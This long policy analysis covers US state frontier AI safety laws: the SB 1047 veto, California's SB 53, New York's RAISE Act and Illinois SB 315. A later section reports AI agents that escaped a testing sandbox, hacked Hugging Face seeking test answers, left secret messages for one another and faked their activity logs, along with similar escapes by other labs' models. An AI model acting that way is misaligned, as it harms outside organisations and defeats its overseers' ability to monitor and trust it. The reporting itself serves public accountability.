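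Researchers were also divided. More than 70 academics backed the bill, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it in Fortune magazine, arguing that its "kill switch" would in effect destroy open-source AI. California members of Congress cited her article prominently in a letter against the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, in her own statement. Opposition from Pelosi and other members of the state's delegation was damaging to a Democratic bill, especially since the governor deciding whether to sign it was also a Democrat.

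Li's claim about the kill switch did not match the bill's text. The Assembly committee's staff had written in June that the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, and the final bill kept that limit. A company that published a model's weights would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. But because it could not recall those copies, it would have had to be surer of the model's safety before releasing it, and for the most capable models that might have meant not releasing the weights at all. Supporters could regard this as the purpose of the bill, but it would still have been a real loss for researchers who depended on downloading the best models.

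### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he rejected two of the standard arguments against it: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in the national security side of AI. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models could prove equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical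 trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

The same day, Newsom announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help the state develop better rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was the first expert he named.

Supporters doubted that Newsom's veto letter gave his real reasons. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Wealthy opponents could surely reach the governor more easily than most people. It is unclear whether they changed his mind, and the blog's anonymous sources, who all supported the bill, were in no position to know.

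### Is size a poor proxy for risk?

Wiener answered in the sponsors' statement that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the two criticisms are compatible, because if danger depends on how people use a model, a size threshold will miss some dangerous small models and burden some harmless large ones.

That reasoning suits some uses better than others. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that adapts a large model for paralegal work. Regulators could sensibly hold that company responsible for bad legal advice, since it chose the use and knows its customers. But SB 1047 was about attackers who adapt a model to help build a weapon, and they won't comply with California's rules on high-risk uses. The developer is the last party in the chain that a state can expect to obey the law. A model can also be dangerous even if most people use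 it for basic tasks. The same system that drafts emails may answer a question about pathogens, and the bill required developers to test for that ability without regulating the email drafting.

Newsom's point about small models was stronger. He named no small model that posed such a danger, but the Assembly committee's staff also thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm. The sponsors could reply that the bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the compute threshold every year from 2027. This power was limited, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million, and the agency could not change that figure.

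Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations. If the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still be exempt, because it would cost only $50 million, below the bill's $100 million minimum. If the price of computing power then halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would also cost $50 million and be exempt. The agency could have raised the effective threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered it below the amount of computing that $100 million would buy, which grows as chips improve.

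The sponsors had accepted the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them. Covering cheaper models would have provoked more opposition from the industry, and Newsom, who also worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, did not propose it. A gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law. It is a reason to reject the law only if the law would make the public or regulators less vigilant, and he offered no evidence that it would. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed much lighter duties on developers, so the weight of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to him than how it determined which models to cover.

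Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is harder to assess. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since scientists had helped shape it. But nobody could test models that did not yet exist, so support for the bill had to rest on forecasts. Newsom accepted that the state should act before a disaster, but he also wanted evidence about how the risks were developing and did not say how much would be enough.

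### What each side took from the veto

Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill", and he promised to work with the new expert group the following year. The campaign's most practical lesson for any future bill was to get the governor's objections early, since both chambers had passed SB 1047 before he vetoed it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power" of a rich industry, which suggested that advocates should build a larger coalition.

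Some supporters wanted to go much further in that direction. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to the safety movement, asked whether it should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing a single large AI bill. Astral Codex Ten noted that socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 sympathetically, and suggested that opposing large technology companies had made the safety groups more credible on the left. Several supporters warned the industry that it had defeated the mildest bill it would ever be offered.

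The industry was more conciliatory in public. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto but called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected more work on standards in 2025. Kohler and Klaus, who belonged to neither camp, thought that early provisions such as the perjury penalties had drawn attacks on the bill for little benefit. They advised its supporters to keep the mandatory baseline and the independent audits, and to be open about how much they were willing to slow AI development.

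Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had argued against the bill, warned the safety groups that an alliance with everyone who disliked AI would turn them into "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested that they break SB 1047 into smaller parts and try again with audits, whistleblower protections, or transparency requirements. He expected a serious effort on any one of these to produce something sensible.

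## What have safety groups got into state law since the veto?

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws since Newsom vetoed SB 1047: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor to check. None of the three laws includes the strictest part of SB 1047, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

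### The expert report that followed the veto

Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence but hadn't said how much evidence would be enough. The experts he appointed answered that question in June 2025. Their leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

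In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group counted simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms that had already happened, partly because the science of testing AI models was still immature. Accepting such evidence helped anyone who wanted to regulate before a disaster.

The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their models and others can check it. The checks it suggested included whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later highlighted the report's comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers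 also know far more than anyone else about the risks of their own products.

The report also helped politically. Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice, and Li's name on the report made it harder for opponents to dismiss such a bill as the work of one faction.

### California: SB 53

On 9 July, 22 days after the report came out, Wiener announced amendments that added safety disclosures to SB 53, a bill he was already carrying. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. There was still some continuity with SB 1047, as Nathan Calvin, who had explained that bill's amendments on behalf of the Action Fund, was now general counsel at Encode, according to a press release from Encode AI (2025).

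SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not punish employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

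The law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, as the committee's staff put it. It sets no standard for how they do so. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of what it found and then do whatever its framework prescribes. Releasing the model would break the law if the framework rules out release, but the company's executives can release it if the framework leaves the decision to them.

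SB 53 was a deliberate move away from liability. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". It also pointed to one duty it believed no other government had imposed. If a model deceives its developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty excludes deception that appears only in a test designed to provoke it.

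SB 53 became weaker again over the summer. The committee had approved it by 10 votes to 0, but before members saw it again on 11 September, Wiener made many changes to meet opponents' objections. The most important change removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Staff noted that the audits had been in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so removing them moved the bill away from the report it was supposed to implement.

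Several of the smaller changes also limited what outsiders could learn:

- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. This excluded many auditors and red-teamers, the people whom companies hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. They send confidential summaries to the state instead, normally every three months.
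- The theft of a model became a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft itself.

Because of the third change, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California under this provision until someone was hurt, by which time the warning would be much less useful. Wiener also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which companies the law covered.

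The committee's list of the bill's registered supporters included unions, children's organisations, many safety groups and only one frontier developer, Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all opposed SB 1047, were not listed on either side. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.

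In a joint letter, these last three groups complained that the bill ignored small developers with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wiener had just strengthened this objection by raising the revenue threshold to placate opponents, which exempted more of these developers. They could also quote the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, and they were right that this part of SB 53 departed from its report. But their other requests would have made the law less strict. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation, and they thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error.

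Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had acted before California's. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. As introduced, the bill required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* records that an amendment removed this duty. The amended bill still required developers to have a safety framework and report incidents promptly. Its penalties were up to ten times SB 53's for a first violation and higher for later ones.

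A bill that passes in New York does not go to the governor immediately. Kathy Hochul received this one only in December (Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). By then Newsom had signed SB 53, so Hochul could compare the bill with a weaker law from another large Democratic state. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign as well. In October, after he had signed, it suggested that she might also bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules.

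Hochul went further than that. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed to replace the entire bill with the exact wording of California's law. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the original bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes the following year. New Yorkers call this second bill a chapter amendment. It explains why accounts of the RAISE Act give such different dates:

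| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the original bill |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with an agreement to change it |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended law takes effect |

In her approval message, Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the article that legislators had passed. Large developers must now implement, publish and follow a framework much like California's, and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut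 the maximum penalties by 90% and postponed enforcement until 2027.

The provisions legislators kept may matter more than any of these losses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" for the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office that oversees them. Without going back to the legislature, the department can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements that it thinks would help safety, although it could use that power sparingly or not at all. By contrast, Wiener gave up a specialist regulator in the last weeks of SB 1047, and SB 53 never had one.

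In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Bores and Gounardes claimed to have won despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". This is the winners' account of their opponents, and it doesn't fit well with how much of the original bill they lost. Berman and Oberfield judged that the governor's amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach.

### Illinois: SB 315

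Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier law and the first to require annual independent audits. In June 2025, California's working group mentioned Illinois and New York as states where legislators were considering annual third-party audits. New York's legislators dropped their audit requirement, and Wiener dropped his three months later. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech put audits into a broader bill that also required large chatbot providers to have child-protection plans. The General Assembly's website lists the bill as Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

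The bill that succeeded, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315, was narrower. It became public on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House then approved it unanimously, with Didech sponsoring it there. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and testified for it.

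Most of SB 315 copies California's law, including the definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk. The main addition is an audit. The version that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to carry out the audit every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier safety.

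The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any material deviation. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

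An audit of this kind can show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether its promises were adequate. Wisor said on the day of the signing that an auditor might confirm that a developer had taken steps A, B, C and D as promised, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". As a next step, he wanted outsiders to judge how dangerous a model was and whether it was ready for release.

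OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the risks it addressed were a federal matter. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could together create "a de facto national direction of travel" if their laws were aligned.

The opposition came mainly from TechNet and from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Jeremy Kudon, the network's director, called audits an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. But the duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. Kudon's better argument was that $500 million would become an ordinary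 revenue for an AI company, and that small firms building on other companies' models might also come under the definition.

He also said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to the local station Cities 92.9. TechNet worried that without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Didech replied that legislators had looked into this and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, that could do the work (Rewind 93.5). Both sides could be right, since a firm can be competent before any accreditation exists. The objection is stronger when an auditor must decide whether a company has complied with a vague framework, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" gives the auditor very little to check.

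Supporters of the Illinois bill made fewer concessions to pass it than their counterparts in California or New York. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that the first version would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor, and amendments added qualifications for auditors. Other changes postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had asked for amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI, much as SB 53 had barred local rules on frontier models.

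The delay mainly affects the audits, because every large developer that meets Illinois's definition already has to publish a framework under California law. The Senate's text also gave the audits some protection. It would let companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead of Illinois's, as California does, but only if that standard also required comparable audits.

### Did moderation pay?

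The duties in these bills became much lighter after 2024 and then somewhat heavier, as a comparison of their main provisions shows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
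| Broad rule-making power for a state agency | No, only over limited subjects | No | Yes | No |

Supporters of the strategy can argue that moderation made the later gains possible. Once SB 53 required companies to write frameworks and follow them, an audit requirement added less to their obligations than it would have in 2024. Legislators in New York and Illinois could also use a text that a cautious governor had already signed and the industry had come to tolerate. The votes are consistent with this argument. SB 1047 divided Democrats in the California Assembly, while the Illinois House passed, with no votes against, a bill requiring annual audits.

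But other things changed between 2024 and 2026. Wisor told Illinois senators that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Didech cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. Legislators who heard this might have voted for audits even if SB 53 had never passed. One state's adoption of one provision isn't enough to show whether SB 53 or these other changes explain the vote, though the Illinois bill copies SB 53 closely, which suggests that the earlier law at least saved the bill's drafters much work and argument.

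Even supporters of the laws have described them as mostly requiring what companies had already promised to do. Encode welcomed SB 53 in a press release for codifying "voluntary commitments previously made by the largest AI developers", and Wiener's office used almost the same words. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

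Anthropic also gave the best reason for doing this. It wrote that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back their safety work and disclosures in order to compete. A law matters when voluntary promises become hard to keep, because that is when they are least reliable. If a rival releases a model early by skipping its tests, a company that keeps its promise loses customers, unless the rival faces a penalty for breaking its own.

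SB 53 provides only part of this protection. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law holds it only to its current framework. A company under pressure could weaken its framework and then release the model, and the state could not penalise either step. The company would have to make the change public, which might embarrass it. The fine for breaking the framework is also small. At $1 million, it is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company it applies to.

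The Illinois audits have the same limitation, since they measure a company against a framework that it wrote and can rewrite. New York's rulemaking power is the most likely way to overcome this under the existing laws, but the RAISE Act describes that power mainly in terms of requiring more reporting.

Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Schweikert that the "real question" was whether these laws would lead to stronger ones or whether modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm". California's working group had warned more generally that early choices about governance can shape policy for a long time. The three laws now share most of their text, and companies value that uniformity, so a fourth state that wanted to require more would have to break with a standard that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed.

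Wisor's next proposal, to let outsiders decide whether a model is ready for release, would test that support. Even SB 1047 left the first judgement about a model's safety to its developer, and the state could only challenge that judgement in court.

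## Have the state laws changed what AI developers do?

The laws have changed what developers publish, but there is little public evidence so far that they have changed how developers build or test models. Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 applied throughout 2026.

A law like SB 53 could lead a company to adopt a safety practice it would otherwise have skipped, or give it a stronger reason to keep a promise it had already made. The company could also respond only by writing a new document about what it was already doing.

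### The published frameworks

Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. Little of this was new. Anthropic said that much of the framework had evolved from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted voluntarily in 2023, and the company was already publishing reports on its tests of each new model.

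Anthropic also kept its new framework, written for legal compliance, separate from its older policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law requires. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. Any company could keep its most ambitious promises out of the legal document and later drop them without breaking this law.

Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. However, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. The finding comes from the latest AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.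 These promises would have constrained the companies most, but SB 53 never required them, so weakening or abandoning them is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

No state office is responsible for evaluating the frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would therefore depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". Both papers assessed the text of the law, not the companies' documents. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

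Even sympathisers describe SB 53 as unfinished. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, treats how much detail a framework must contain as something California is still deciding. Singer and another co-author had helped write the expert report behind the law, so they had reason to judge it favourably. They called it "a critical first step" but wanted the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

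### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

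OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", which it said it had clarified in the safety report released with the model, and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

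If OpenAI was right, a company can write a vague framework and wait until a release to decide what it means. Even under the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI could have complied by changing its framework first and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demanded so little.

Under SB 53, critics could allege that OpenAI had violated state law and could be fined, whereas a year earlier they could only have accused it of breaking its word. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public.

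### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct route to the internet. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software from outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they found a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The break-in involved about 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own.

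SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with the definition of that term, which is the same in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

| Type of reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
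|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Damage far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury | Control lost, but no known death or injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The last clause requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe as well as deception, and it excludes any evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task and had not, as far as they knew, planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the law's wording. They thought the catastrophic-risk condition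 would be the hardest to meet, because the break-in did limited damage, far short of mass casualties.

They also doubted in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public account showed the agents trying to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its investigation. It found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring, so the case for a duty to report was stronger in September than in July, though the condition about catastrophic risk was still open to argument.

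Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had already told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped their testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Meta disclosed a similar breach. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Because they caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, only the deception clause could have required the companies to report them.

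### How the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta voluntarily disclosed their incidents, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. None of these incidents is known to have become public through state reporting.

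Companies may still have reported to the state in private. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives developers a confidential channel for incident reports and for summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these reports and summaries, as well as whistleblower reports, from California's public records law. Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it has received, and the public cannot tell how many employees have used the law's whistleblower protections. From 2027, SB 53 requires anonymised annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports.

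A mandatory report might have contained less information than OpenAI released publicly. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short description. They would rather have developers report anything unexpected that changes the government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody has been hurt, and let officials ask follow-up questions.

But voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Calvin said their report was good but did not cover "OpenAI's organizational failures". Illinois's auditors will have wider access starting in 2028.

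Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is defending his own bill while running for Congress, but the vetoed text did require annual audits from 2026. An auditor might have found that OpenAI was missing warnings from its own systems, but would have been less likely to find a software flaw that nobody knew about.

### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according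 to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that it had been open about its own investigation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53 (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Both are general laws that the state could use without a frontier AI bill. Alabama, which has no law like SB 53, opened an investigation of OpenAI in August under its consumer protection laws (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

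SB 53 could still help in cases like these. Bonta claims that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, and a law that makes companies publish more promises gives prosecutors more statements to check. The law has been less useful for finding out what happened. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but that it has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

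### New practices, binding promises and paperwork

The clearest change in what developers did during 2026 came after the break-in. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security controls, and said that tightening security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 did not require OpenAI to pause the work or tighten its security.

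In August OpenAI asked California to make similar precautions compulsory. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that the new rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. OpenAI was already paying for these precautions, so it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

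Of the practices that SB 53 itself requires, the one most likely to be new is the confidential summary of internal risks that large developers send to the state. It gives officials regular information about models that the public has not seen. It is not publicly known whether the summaries have led a company to run an extra test or an official to ask a question.

To show that SB 53 created a new safety practice, a researcher would need to find a test or safeguard that a company adopted after the law passed and that neither the summer's incidents nor customer pressure could explain. Smaller developers, which do not have to publish a framework, offer a rough comparison. If they adopted the same safeguards at the same time, the law probably was not the cause.

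Evidence that the law had made promises binding could include a company delaying a release because its framework required another test, or keeping an expensive safeguard in its legal framework while dropping similar promises from its voluntary policy. If frameworks merely repeat older policies, and staffing, testing and release decisions stay the same, the law has mostly produced paperwork. Companies hold most of the records that could show which has happened, though Bonta's lawsuit may bring some of OpenAI's into court.

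## Did state frontier bills provoke the federal preemption push?

State frontier bills prompted some of the first drafts of federal preemption and some of the first calls for it, and they probably contributed to the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025. But the campaign for preemption would very likely have existed without them, because states were considering hundreds of other AI bills by then, and companies and members of Congress objected to many of those too.

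These claims need different evidence. The first requires only examples of people who called for preemption early and gave SB 1047 as a reason. Showing that frontier bills caused the moratorium would require linking its text or its backers to those bills. The claim that there would have been no push without frontier bills depends on what companies and Congress would have done if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. The best guide to that is how they reacted to other state AI laws.

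### The first calls for preemption

Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has the best claim to have invented the moratorium. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a post in which he proposed a "learning period moratorium", a pause on new AI rules while policymakers studied which problems needed them. The reading list in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer 2025) dates the post to 29 May 2024. California's frontier bill, SB 1047, had been public since February, and the state Senate had passed it eight days before the post, so the timing doesn't rule out that frontier bills inspired the idea.

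Thierer's timing doesn't show that he was reacting to SB 1047 either, because Colorado enacted its algorithmic discrimination law the same month. When Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed that law, he asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would limit and preempt differing state rules (Thierer 2025, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*). So one of the earliest calls for preemption came from a governor worried about a law that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

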